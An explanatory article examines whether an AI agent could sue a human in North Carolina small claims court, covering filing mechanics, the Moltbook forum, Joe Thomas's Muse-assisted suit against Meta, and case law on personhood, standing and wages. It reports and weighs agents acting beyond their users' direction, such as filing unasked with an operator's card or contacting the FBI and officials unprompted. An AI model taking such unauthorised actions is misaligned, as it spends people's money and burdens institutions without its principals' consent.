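| Step | What the court asks for | Could an OpenClaw agent do it? |
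|---|---|---|
| Prepare the forms | Complaint, summons, and a declaration about the defendant's military service | Alone, if it knew the defendant's name and address |
| Sign | The signature of the plaintiff or a lawyer | It could type a name, but a valid signature probably needed a human |
| Pay | $96 | With its operator's card |
| File | Online, by mail or in person | Online, with an email address and login from its operator |
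| Serve the defendant | Delivery by the sheriff for $30, or by certified mail with sworn proof | It could pay the sheriff with its operator's card, but sworn proof needed a human |
| Attend the hearing | The plaintiff before a magistrate | No, this needed a human |

The paperwork would have been the easiest part. On its *Durham County Small Claims* page, the North Carolina Judicial Branch asks for three copies each of the complaint and the summons, which tells the defendant when to appear. The state also offers Guide & File, a free online tool that fills in the forms from the user's answers to questions. An agent that can use a website could answer the questions, but not all of them truthfully, because the complaint form has boxes only for an individual or a corporation, and an agent is neither. If the defendant was the agent's operator, their name and address were probably on the computer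 the agent ran on.

By October 2025 the state had extended its electronic court system to all 100 counties (North Carolina Judicial Branch, 2025). Lawyers have to file electronically, but people who represent themselves can choose whether to, according to the Branch's *Judicial Community*. Guide & File covers claims for money owed, and the Branch's *Services* lists them among the cases that users can also file online. Users need an account, and the login they create for Guide & File's questions also works on the filing site, according to the help page of Odyssey File & Serve, the filing system. An agent with a borrowed email address and card might therefore have completed and submitted a complaint in one session. Online filing also makes the tight timetable more plausible, since nobody had to wait for a clerk's office to open on Monday morning.

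The fee would have stopped an agent with no access to its operator's money. Durham's clerk takes cash, cards, certified checks, money orders and business checks. Cryptocurrency isn't on the list, so an agent that had earned tokens by trading would still have needed someone's card.

The signature is harder to classify because software can type a name on a line, and a clerk who receives the form online can't easily tell who typed it. A human who signed openly on the agent's behalf would have needed an exception that lets someone who isn't a lawyer represent another party in small claims court. Teaching material from the UNC School of Government, which trains the state's magistrates, describes two. An employee or other representative can appear for a company, and a property manager can sign and appear for a landlord in an eviction case. Neither covers an operator who signs for a piece of software.

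A human has to deliver the papers, but a sheriff's deputy can do it, and the plaintiff only has to pay the $30. For certified mail, the North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts requires the plaintiff to file a sworn statement with the postal receipt attached, and a program can't take an oath.

An agent acting alone would have failed at the hearing. The plaintiff must appear before the magistrate even if the defendant hasn't answered the complaint. Under a UNC School of Government guide (2026), magistrates check whether the claim belongs in small claims court and then see which parties have appeared. A plaintiff who misses a trial date risks having the case dismissed, according to the North Carolina Judicial Branch. A missed hearing wouldn't have affected the bet, though.

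Filing the suit required an operator's accounts, but the operator may not have had to supervise the agent that day. An agent whose operator had already given it an email account and a card for shopping could have completed the whole filing while the operator was asleep, provided it typed a name on the signature line and the clerk accepted it.

### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook?

The agent's forum posts are the other possible clue to what happened, but they are poor evidence because Moltbook's database was open. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. They also rewrote a live post to prove that they could change other people's text.

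A person could pose as an agent without using this flaw. Anyone with an account could post to Moltbook with a simple command, and the site couldn't check whether an AI had written the post. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. If the total includes Gal Nagli's million automated registrations, the average without them is about 30, still far more than most people would set up by hand.

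Wiz first contacted Moltbook late on January 31, UTC, and the site finished its repairs a little over three hours later. By February 2, a newspaper had reported the viral threat to sue over unpaid overtime, so the threat may well date from before the repairs were finished, when anyone could have posted or edited it.

The open database shows only who could have posted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out who did from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat timer goes off should do so at fairly regular intervals, while a person's instructions disrupt that pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. For an account that posts five times, gaps of 4, 4, 3.5 and 4.5 hours give a coefficient of about 0.1. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours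 also average four hours, but give a coefficient of about 1.3.

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. In Moltbook's first two weeks, 9,838 accounts posted at least five times. By this test, 15.3% of them were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

These percentages aren't very stable. Li's first version of the study, finished five days earlier, put the autonomous share at 26.5% and the human-influenced share at 36.8%. It covered fewer days and included accounts with only three posts. In that version, irregular accounts were more likely to belong to Twitter users with no followers and to post promotional material. Both patterns disappeared in the larger dataset, so the main remaining support for the method is a natural experiment.

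The experiment came from the security breach, which took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February. Afterwards, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and concluded that agents with active human operators had returned first. But the 36.9% seems to be left over from the first version. The newer figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller but still large. Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart because scheduled agents came back before the operators did, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation.

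Timing is an indirect measure of who controls an agent. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's laptop was asleep. Another agent's owner may write "pick fights about wages" into its personality file once and never intervene again. Li's test would probably count the first agent as human-influenced and the second as autonomous.

Li also looked for the earliest posts on six viral topics. The first accounts to write about AI consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular posting rhythms. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account whose rhythm was in the middle range. Such material fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the outage, which Li takes as evidence that it had depended on human effort. Li attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions and reaches no conclusion about the talk of a secret language. Li concludes that the consciousness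 claims, the religion and the manifestos were "likely human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

None of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous account. This is limited evidence, because Li could classify the posting rhythm of only four of the first posters. Since 84.7% of all classifiable accounts were not autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The fall in anti-human posts is better evidence, although Li's keywords were broad. In the first version, a post counted as anti-human if it contained the words "humans are".

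The lawsuit isn't one of the six topics, and nobody can look up the plaintiff's posting rhythm because its name isn't public. Li's results mainly give a rough idea of what was normal on Moltbook. In the first two weeks, human steering was common, and probably more common than agents left to their own schedules. It would be surprising if the agent that sued were an exception, because going to court took accounts and money that only people had.

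### How much of the suit was the agent's own idea?

"An AI agent sued a human" could describe at least four events, which differ in how much the agent did. Each would leave different traces in the agent's logs.

1. A human writes everything and puts an agent's name on the complaint. The logs would contain nothing about a lawsuit.
2. A human orders the suit and the agent drafts it. The logs would contain the order, followed by the draft.
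3. The agent proposes the suit and a human approves it. The agent would have raised the idea of suing before any human did.
4. The agent acts unasked. The logs would show a filing with no instruction or approval, and the operator might learn of it from a card statement.

The available evidence suggests that a person came up with the idea for the February filing. People were already sharing jokes about agents taking their owners to court, and Polymarket had listed exactly what a filing would need to contain. A person who had seen both did not need an agent to suggest suing. Whether that person wrote the complaint or had an agent draft it is close to a guess. It seems a little more likely that an agent drafted it, because anyone who ran an OpenClaw agent could have it produce a plausible complaint in a minute or two, and using it would have made the stunt more authentic.

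It's also possible that the agent came up with the suit. It might have written the viral post about unpaid overtime, and its operator might have filed the suit because they thought it would be funny to take the threat literally. But if the operator had told the agent to "go viral" a day earlier, it would be hard to say whose idea the lawsuit was.

A filing that nobody had asked for or approved is the least likely of the four possibilities, perhaps a few percent at most. The agent would have had to choose a defendant, find the right county, get through the online system, sign, and spend $96 of its operator's money, all without the operator noticing in time. If the operator was the defendant, his own money would have paid the fee to sue him for $100. He would also have had a remarkable story to tell. The man behind the founding agent of Crustafarianism was happy to tell people what it had done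 while he slept, but no operator is known to have come forward about a lawsuit. That isn't proof, since an operator might have kept quiet out of embarrassment or worry about the legal consequences.

The court file could help show who filed the suit. A signature in a human's name would make it very unlikely that the agent had filed without being asked. If the papers were filed online, the filing system should have a record of whose account submitted them. Only the agent's logs could show who first thought of suing.

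### Joe Thomas and his Muse agent

A lawsuit from November 2026 is better documented. Joe Thomas, who owns an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta for $75,000 in Oconee County. He told a reporter that his AI agent "filed the whole lawsuit herself." The agent runs on Muse, Meta's personal agent, and Thomas calls it Baby Mia, after his granddaughter.

Koebler (2026) reported the story in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* for the technology news site 404 Media. The agent had been running parts of Thomas's business for a few months and making AI-generated videos for its Facebook pages. When he gave it access to the pages themselves, Meta's moderation system apparently misidentified the agent as a hacker and disabled them. Thomas gets his customers through Facebook ads, and the complaint claims he lost at least $25,000 worth of work.

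Besides the lawsuit, the agent contacted lawyers, Thomas's representative in Congress, the Better Business Bureau, the California attorney general and the FBI. It filed complaints with two federal agencies, sent Meta threatening legal letters and, according to Thomas, faxed the White House. It also set up a call with the office of Senator Tim Scott, which listed the agent as someone to keep informed about the case. After Scott's office got involved, a human at Meta contacted Thomas, and he soon got his pages back. He is still pursuing the $75,000.

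Koebler obtained a copy of the complaint from the court, so this suit certainly exists. How much of the work the agent did is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from Thomas. According to Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026), he told Koebler that he had "done nothing in this case", but also that he had signed the paperwork and that the agent had pushed him to sue. By his account, the agent proposed the suit and did the work, and he approved it. Some evidence of the agent's activity doesn't depend on Thomas's word. The agent emailed Koebler four times, and its name appears on a form from the senator's office.

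The agent named as plaintiff in North Carolina may have contributed nothing except a name, while the agent in South Carolina seems to have done most of what a paralegal would do for a human plaintiff. The name on a complaint is therefore poor evidence of an agent's ability, since a person with $96 could put any name on the form. Finding a court, drafting a claim and filing it do take ability, and by November a consumer product could apparently do all three if its user signed.

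Thomas's case doesn't show that an OpenClaw agent could have done the same in February. His agent had months of access to his email and business, and nine months is a long time in AI development. The filed complaint also doesn't show that the legal work was good. Koebler notes that the suit may well fail, and the amount sought in the complaint is three times the $25,000 loss described there. Thomas hopes a judge will let the agent be heard in court, since Meta built it and believes in it. Until a judge agrees, Thomas will probably have to speak for himself.

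### More work for the courts

Thomas's case convinced Koebler that people using agents will leave public institutions "utterly hammered". His evidence comes mostly from his own inbox. People with minor technical problems were already sending him many AI-written emails, and now their agents write to him too. He gives no figures for courts, and his inbox doesn't measure their caseloads. But Thomas's agent did contact about a dozen people and institutions over one man's Facebook pages, and most of them had to spend human time on the message or ignore it.

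Courts have some protection that a senator's office lacks, because filing a lawsuit costs money. If someone told an agent to file fifty small claims in North Carolina overnight, drafting them might cost almost nothing, but the filing fees would come to $4,800, and the sheriff would charge another $1,500 to deliver the papers. The plaintiff would then have to attend fifty hearings or risk losing the cases by default. But Guide & File also produces the petition that lets poor plaintiffs sue without paying in advance, and an agent could fill that in as easily as the complaint.

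Many people wanted help with court forms before agents could fill them in. Guide & File launched across North Carolina in August 2020 and had generated 100,000 filings by May 2025, or roughly 1,750 a month. Some users would have filed anyway, on paper or through a lawyer, so the figure doesn't show how many extra cases the tool created. But it suggests that many people will use free software to prepare a case, even if they have to answer every question themselves.

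Some of the extra cases would deserve a court's time. North Carolina's clerks can't give legal advice or help people complete the forms, and the North Carolina Department of Justice's *A Citizen's Guide to Small Claims Court* tells plaintiffs not to ask them for help drafting a complaint. A tenant with a good claim for a $600 deposit may give up at that point, and an agent could help her get to the hearing. But agents don't speed up the work of the courthouse staff who process each complaint, the deputy who may have to deliver it, or the magistrate who has to hear it.

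Having to attend a hearing will discourage many people from filing weak claims, but only if they want to win the case. Someone who files to win a bet or get a screenshot only needs the clerk to accept the form, and can then skip the hearing and let the court dismiss the case.

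## Can an AI agent be a plaintiff in an American court?

Under current law, an AI agent almost certainly cannot be a plaintiff in an American court, although no American court seems to have ruled on an agent that tried. The agent's main problem in North Carolina would have been that the law recognizes it as neither a human nor an organization. It would also have had trouble showing that it had lost $100, or that the defendant owed the money to the agent rather than to its operator.

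Press coverage in February tended to treat these problems as one. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* lists rights, standing and capacity together as things that only people and legal entities have. Artificial Lawyer concluded directly from the agent's lack of personhood that the suit was a stunt. Their answer was probably right, but courts handle the problems differently. A suit in the wrong person's name can often go ahead once somebody corrects the name, but a plaintiff that doesn't legally exist can't fix that defect.

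### Three tests for a plaintiff

An ordinary debt illustrates the differences between the three tests, which Polymarket's rules also mentioned. Suppose a client owes a freelance designer $100. She has capacity, the ability to sue at all, because she is an adult. She has standing, an injury that fits the claim, because she hasn't received her $100. She is also the real party in interest, because the client owes the money to her. If her neighbor sues the client out of sympathy, he has capacity, but he has lost nothing and the client owes him nothing. If she did the job through her company and then sues in her own name, she has capacity and may well have suffered a loss, but the company is the real party in interest.

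The agent most clearly fails the capacity requirement. Under North Carolina's older cases, only natural persons (humans) and artificial persons such as corporations can sue or be sued, unless a statute provides otherwise. One early opinion concerned a railroad's "relief department", which had a name and made contracts but had never been incorporated. Under its reasoning, anyone with a claim had to sue the railroad or the human who made the contract. The department was a defendant, but the same reasoning applies to plaintiffs. An AI agent also has a name and does things, but only the person or company behind it is a legal person.

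Standing is harder to apply. Federal courts require a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, traceable to the defendant, and probably remediable by a judgment, according to *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, on FindLaw. An agent that owns nothing can't lose $100. If the defendant had paid, the money would have gone into an account the operator controlled. Emotional distress would be an injury if the agent could feel it, but nobody has shown that it can. The federal test is only a guide here because it comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts, not state courts.

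If anybody owed anything for the agent's work, the real party in interest was probably the operator, who supplied the agent and presumably paid for the language model it used. If he ran the agent for a business, the real party in interest might be the business.

### Which rules bind a magistrate?

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Rule 9. Pleading special matters* (2013) requires any party that isn't a natural person to state facts showing its legal existence and its capacity to sue. A company can do this in one sentence by naming the state that chartered it, but an AI agent's operator would have no such facts to state truthfully. A defendant who wants to contest a plaintiff's legal existence or capacity must deny it specifically.

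The rule can end even a real company's case. Delaware suspended the charter of Atlantic Coast Properties, a corporation, in March 2013 over unpaid taxes, and two months later North Carolina suspended its permission to do business there, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *None Of Your Business In Our Jurisdiction*. A trial judge then dismissed the company's petition for good, partly because it hadn't pleaded its legal existence. In 2017 the majority of an appeals panel agreed, and Midpage's summary of the case indicates that they treated the omission as a lack of standing. So judges, like journalists, can conflate capacity and standing. The panel was divided, so the ruling is an uncertain guide, but an agent would be in a weaker position than a company that had once legally existed.

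The North Carolina General Assembly's *Rule 17. Parties plaintiff and defendant; capacity* (2009) requires every claim to be pursued in the name of the real party in interest, with exceptions for people like executors, guardians and trustees, who may sue in their own names for someone else's benefit.

It isn't obvious that either rule applies in small claims court, which has its own statutes, starting at G.S. 7A-210. Under Rule 1 of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the rules govern civil cases in the district courts unless a statute prescribes a different procedure. A magistrate's judgment in a small claim counts as a judgment of the district court. *Magistrates' Procedure in Small Claims Cases* (Crenshaw, 2026), a guide for the state's magistrates, reasonably concludes that the general rules fill gaps in the small claims statutes.

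Rule 17 fills such a gap, so it binds a magistrate. The guide tells magistrates to check that each plaintiff who appears is the party legally entitled to the money. If not, the magistrate should let the right party take over the case, and may dismiss it if that doesn't happen within a reasonable time. In Crenshaw's example, a property manager sues in its own name for rent that the landlord is entitled to, and the landlord becomes the plaintiff.

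Whether Rule 9(a) applies is less certain. Section 7A-216 of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Small Claim Actions in District Court* requires no particular form for a complaint, as long as "a person of common understanding" can tell what it means, and bars motions that attack a complaint's legal or formal sufficiency. A magistrate could reasonably read this as a different procedure that displaces Rule 9(a). The missing sentence about legal existence would then not defeat the suit by itself.

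But 7A-216 only relaxes how a plaintiff may write a complaint. It doesn't allow something that can't be a party to sue, and it still requires the signature of "the party or his attorney". It also lets the magistrate order the plaintiff to improve the statement of the claim before the case proceeds. An operator given such an order would have to explain in writing what the plaintiff was.

Crenshaw's flowcharts have no separate step for capacity, so a magistrate who followed them would probably treat the problem as one about the real party in interest, ask who was entitled to the $100, and invite that person to step in. The ruling wouldn't settle the law for other cases. The losing party could also appeal to a district judge, who would hold a new trial.

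### Why a clerk might accept the complaint

A plaintiff files a small claim with the clerk of superior court in the county where the defendant lives, and marks it "Small Claim" to ask for a magistrate. The claim has to be for $10,000 or less and seek money, the return of property or an eviction. A demand for $100 qualifies, and so would a demand for money over emotional distress, whatever its merits.

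These statutes don't require the clerk to investigate whether the plaintiff exists. The clerk may order a clearer complaint but doesn't have to, and a form with a human-sounding name on it would give the clerk no reason to. Some hopeless cases therefore get a file number. The arrangement is still sensible, because whether a party can sue is a legal question, and a clerk who turned people away for having hopeless cases would be deciding those cases without a hearing.

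A small claim in North Carolina formally begins when the clerk issues a summons, not when the plaintiff files the complaint. The clerk issues the summons after the chief district judge assigns the case to a magistrate. If the judge hasn't assigned it within five days, the case moves to the ordinary civil docket with an ordinary summons. A complaint may therefore be on file for a few days before there is an action. Under Polymarket's rules the filing was enough, so this delay probably wouldn't have mattered to the traders.

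The statutes also require the trial date in a small claim to be no later than 30 days after the action begins, which could help someone trying to find the case. If somebody filed the agent's complaint around February 1 and it stayed in small claims court, the hearing should have taken place by about the second week of March, unless the magistrate postponed it. The county's records should therefore contain an outcome as well as a complaint.

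### If the operator is on both sides

The jokes on Moltbook were about agents suing "my human", so the defendant may have been the operator. Under Rule 17, the magistrate would then name the operator as the plaintiff too, because he would be the one entitled to the money. The result would be absurd, since a judgment for the plaintiff would order him to pay himself $100.

No court has a reason to hear a case in which a person is effectively suing himself. American judges describe standing as a question of whether the plaintiff and the defendant have a real controversy, and one person can't have a legal controversy with himself. The small claims statutes don't mention the situation, presumably because no one thought it necessary. The magistrate would probably dismiss the case for lack of a proper plaintiff.

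A friend who agreed to be the defendant would at least be a different person. The friend couldn't lose just by staying silent, because small claims court treats an unanswered complaint as denied, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim. If the friend filed an answer admitting everything, a busy magistrate might enter judgment for a plaintiff that didn't exist, but a judge who learned that the two sides had arranged the dispute would have good grounds to dismiss the case.

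The suit makes most sense against a stranger who used the agent's work without paying for it. If the operator replaced the agent as plaintiff, the case would be an ordinary dispute over a small bill.

### Whales, a bird and a monkey

Animals are the closest thing to a precedent for the agent as plaintiff. In October 2004, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided Cetacean Community v. Bush. The only plaintiff was a "community" of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, named by their self-appointed lawyer. He wanted the government to review the Navy's use of a powerful low-frequency sonar in wartime and at times of threat, because its pulses allegedly injured the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating.

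The judges first concluded that the Constitution doesn't rule out a lawsuit in an animal's name. Congress can authorize suits in the names of corporations, trusts and even ships, as well as infants and adults who can't act for themselves, and the judges saw no reason it couldn't do the same for animals.

They then looked for a statute in which Congress had let animals sue and found none. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and governments and does not mention animals. The lawyer also argued that the whales were an "association", which counts as a person under the law on suits against federal agencies. The court answered that an association is a gathering of people, and that if Congress had meant to take the extraordinary step of letting animals sue, it should have "said so plainly".

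The whales' lawyer had relied on a 1988 Ninth Circuit opinion, which said that the Palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". The 2004 judges called this little more than a rhetorical flourish. The Sierra Club and others had sued alongside the bird, and their right to sue was clear, so nobody had needed to decide whether the bird could sue. An agent's name could stay on a complaint in the same way if a human with a good claim sued alongside it.

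The plaintiff in *Naruto v. Slater*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2018, was a crested macaque who had allegedly photographed himself in 2011 with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. The pictures appeared in a book that named Slater and his company as the copyright owners, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued on the monkey's behalf for copyright infringement.

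The panel thought the 2004 Cetacean decision was wrong but had to follow it. The complaint alleged that Naruto owned the photographs and had lost money, and that was enough for constitutional standing under Cetacean. Naruto still lost, because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly let animals sue. The judges added that the Act implies a human author by giving rights to an author's widow, widower and children. PETA objected that the Act doesn't expressly mention suits by corporations either. The judges replied that the Supreme Court already treats corporations as persons and that humans form and own them. They also awarded Slater his lawyers' fees for the appeal.

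Ships and corporations don't feel anything, so on the reasoning in Cetacean, a lack of consciousness wouldn't keep the agent out of court. But everything on the court's list was there because of a statute or long legal practice, and no statute or practice allows software to sue.

Neither decision would bind a North Carolina court, and both were based on federal statutes, while a claim for $100 of unpaid labor would normally rest on state law. If the claim were for breach of contract, the court might have no statute to check for a plain statement about who can sue. It would then apply the general rule that a party must be a person, and the agent would lose on simpler grounds than the whales did.

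### Thaler's machines

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years trying to get American law to recognize his AI systems as creators. He listed one of them, DABUS, as the inventor on two patent applications. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that an inventor must be a human because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual," which ordinarily means a human being.

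In Thaler v. Perlmutter, Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. According to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett's opinion requires a human to have authored a work in the first instance, but doesn't bar copyright in every work made with AI.

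The court reached this result by reading many parts of the Copyright Act together. Under the Act, a copyright lasts for the author's lifetime and some years beyond, the author's heirs can inherit it, and the author owns it from the start. A machine has no lifetime in the relevant sense, has no heirs, and can't own property, as the National Law Review's *Human Authorship Required* summarizes the argument. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required* adds that the judges didn't treat any one of these features as essential to being an author.

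On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). That leaves the lower court's ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

These cases have limited bearing on the lawsuit because Thaler sued in his own name in both, and nobody doubted that he could. The judges interpreted the words "inventor" and "author" in two federal statutes and did not have to decide whether a machine can be a party.

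The remark about property is the most relevant part, because a right to be paid $100 is a kind of property. If a machine can't own property, it can't be the real party in interest in a suit for the money. But the court was explaining the Copyright Act, and the remark was one of several reasons it gave, so a lawyer couldn't cite it as a ruling on debts. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* points out that the court also left open whether a human who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of what it produces. If courts eventually say yes, the rights in an agent's work would go to a person, much as a North Carolina magistrate would look for the operator behind the agent.

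### State laws against AI personhood

A few states have passed laws on the matter rather than leave it to judges. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the first of these laws to Idaho, where Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
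|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code, without a ban |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state's code |
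| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 but not enacted | Would deny personhood to AI |
| Ohio | Bill, listed as pending in June 2026 | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills, listed as pending in June 2026 | Would deny personhood to AI and other nonhuman things, using Utah's list |

Idaho's law is the most directly about lawsuits, because the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) appears in the part of the state's code on parties to civil actions. An Idaho judge would have little trouble applying it to an AI plaintiff. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bans legal personhood for eleven categories, starting with AI and including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The ban covers any "governmental entity", which includes a court under the definitions in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code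 Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). A Utah judge who let an AI agent sue in its own right would arguably break the law.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota among the states that have ruled out AI personhood. According to Liebman's more precise account, the state's original bill would have banned personhood for AI and even for corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. The Regulatory Review article also listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, although it had been law since April 28, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

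The sponsors of Tennessee's bill cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Their first draft also defined "life" and "natural person". LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records that the Senate cut it to one sentence about who counts as a "person" in the state's code. That sentence would still matter in court, because a litigant could no longer argue that software is a "person" under a statute that lets a "person" sue.

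The Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 for a ban. The sponsor wanted to stop people from using AI "to claim legal standing", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill got no further, but that he has said he may reintroduce revised versions of some of his AI proposals.

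North Carolina isn't on The Regulatory Review's list, so a magistrate there would have had to rely on the ordinary rules. The result would probably have been the same as in the listed states, where the new laws mainly prevent a judge from being persuaded otherwise in the future. Liebman explains that, under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which is how corporations and ships qualify. On that view, a legislature could make AI agents legal persons, and one that has banned legal personhood for them can repeal the ban.

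The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates for animals, is challenging Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. Even if the group wins, an agent in Utah would only return to the legal position that an agent in North Carolina has now.

### Next friends, companies and operators

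A next friend is someone who sues on behalf of a person who can't, usually a child or an adult with a mental incapacity. PETA tried this for Naruto. The Ninth Circuit requires that the plaintiff be unable to bring the case, and that the next friend have a significant relationship with the plaintiff and be truly dedicated to the plaintiff's interests. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. After the appeal was argued, it settled with Slater and tried to have the case dismissed. The judges accused PETA of using the monkey as "an unwitting pawn".

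An operator would have a stronger claim than PETA to a relationship with the party he represents, since he set up the agent and may deal with it every day. He would have a weaker claim to dedication if he were also the defendant or had filed the suit for a bet. But a court would probably never reach those questions, because the federal rule provides next friends for "a minor or incompetent person", and the panel refused to extend it to animals unless Congress authorized it. Judge N.R. Smith noted in a separate opinion that the rules cover corporations in a different provision, which suggests that "person" here means a human. A North Carolina court could read its own rules more broadly, but it would have to explain whose incapacity the next friend was making up for.

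The rules on representation would also be an obstacle for the operator. In North Carolina, a non-lawyer who represents another party may be guilty of practicing law without a license, and the small claims exceptions for companies and landlords wouldn't help him. An operator who signs for his agent is representing somebody else without a license if the agent is a separate person, and has nobody to represent if it isn't. Hiring a lawyer would solve only the licensing problem. The same rules would also stop an agent from appearing at the hearing as its operator's advocate.

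The operator can already take a much better route by forming a limited liability company that runs the agent and holds its accounts. If a customer agrees to pay the company $100 for a job and doesn't pay after the agent does it, the company has capacity to sue because the state recognizes it, standing because it is out $100, and the right to the money because the contract was with the company. It doesn't need a lawyer in small claims court. The agent might have found the customer, written the contract and drafted the complaint.

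But the plaintiff would be the company, so the arrangement wouldn't have satisfied Polymarket's rules. It would also need a human to set up the company and go to the hearing. The Ninth Circuit distinguished corporations from animals partly because humans form and own corporations, so a court might hesitate over a company whose owners had left every decision to software.

In an article Liebman cites, Linda Halsey contends that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The conflict may be smaller than it sounds, because a law can treat a company as a person without treating the software that runs it as one. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from management roles in companies and from owning property, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025).

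The simplest option is for the operator to sue in his own name. If a customer hired him and his agent did the work, he is the creditor, and the court would treat the agent like any other software he had used for the job. He could describe the agent's work in detail in the complaint. Joe Thomas's suit against Meta is of this kind, however much of the work his agent did. This option doesn't help an agent with a grievance against its own operator, because the operator and his company would be the defendants. To sue them, the agent would need a right to payment that belonged to it alone.

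## Could software be owed wages?

Nobody owes an AI agent wages under current American law. Wage statutes protect employees, who almost certainly have to be human. Any money owed under the rules on contracts and payment for services would go to the agent's operator. The agent would therefore have lost on the merits even if a magistrate had overlooked its lack of capacity to sue.

### Is an agent an employee?

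Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938 because working conditions in some industries threatened the "minimum standard of living" that workers need to stay healthy and productive, according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional finding and declaration of policy*. The Act defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer", with special rules for public agencies and farms. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Wage and Hour Act* uses nearly the same definition. It defines "employ" as "to suffer or permit to work", so an employer can owe wages for work he merely allowed. An operator who leaves an agent debugging code overnight has surely permitted something like work.

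To decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, courts look at the economic reality of the arrangement, whatever the contract calls it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, approved this test in a case where exotic dancers sued their clubs for unpaid wages, according to the Overtime Law Blog. The clubs called the dancers contractors, but the court held that they were employees.

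The test distinguishes between two kinds of human worker, employees and independent contractors, and doesn't help decide whether something is a worker at all. Its factors include who controls the work, who pays for the equipment, and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own decisions. By these standards, a restaurant's dishwashing machine would look like an employee, and so would an OpenClaw agent, very much so, because its operator can rewrite its personality, owns the computer it runs on and pays for the model.

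That depends on the word "individual", which neither Act defines. No court seems to have decided in a wage case whether it covers software. The best guide is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), which concerned a law that lets torture victims sue "an individual". The relatives of Azzam Rahim, an American allegedly tortured to death in the West Bank, tried to use it to sue an organization. The justices ruled unanimously that they couldn't, because "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Congress can give the word a broader meaning, but there has to be some sign that it did. The Federal Circuit relied on the same reasoning when it ruled that Stephen Thaler's machine couldn't be an inventor.

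Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the rest of the U.S. Supreme Court about the result, but he thought the word "individual" alone could include corporations and other entities, so he also relied on the law's legislative history. An agent's lawyer could build on his view and argue that "individual" has a broader meaning in a wage statute. The lawyer could add that North Carolina's definition of an employee "includes" any individual, which might leave room for others.

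The rest of the statutes makes that argument very hard to win. Both Acts define a "person" as an individual, a partnership, a corporation or one of several other bodies, so legislators could have used that broader word for employees but didn't. An agent also doesn't pay rent or buy food, so a minimum standard of living means little for it. The state Act generally bars employers from hiring anyone aged 13 or younger, except to deliver newspapers. OpenClaw was about three months old in February, so that rule would generally have barred employers from hiring its agents if they counted as individuals.

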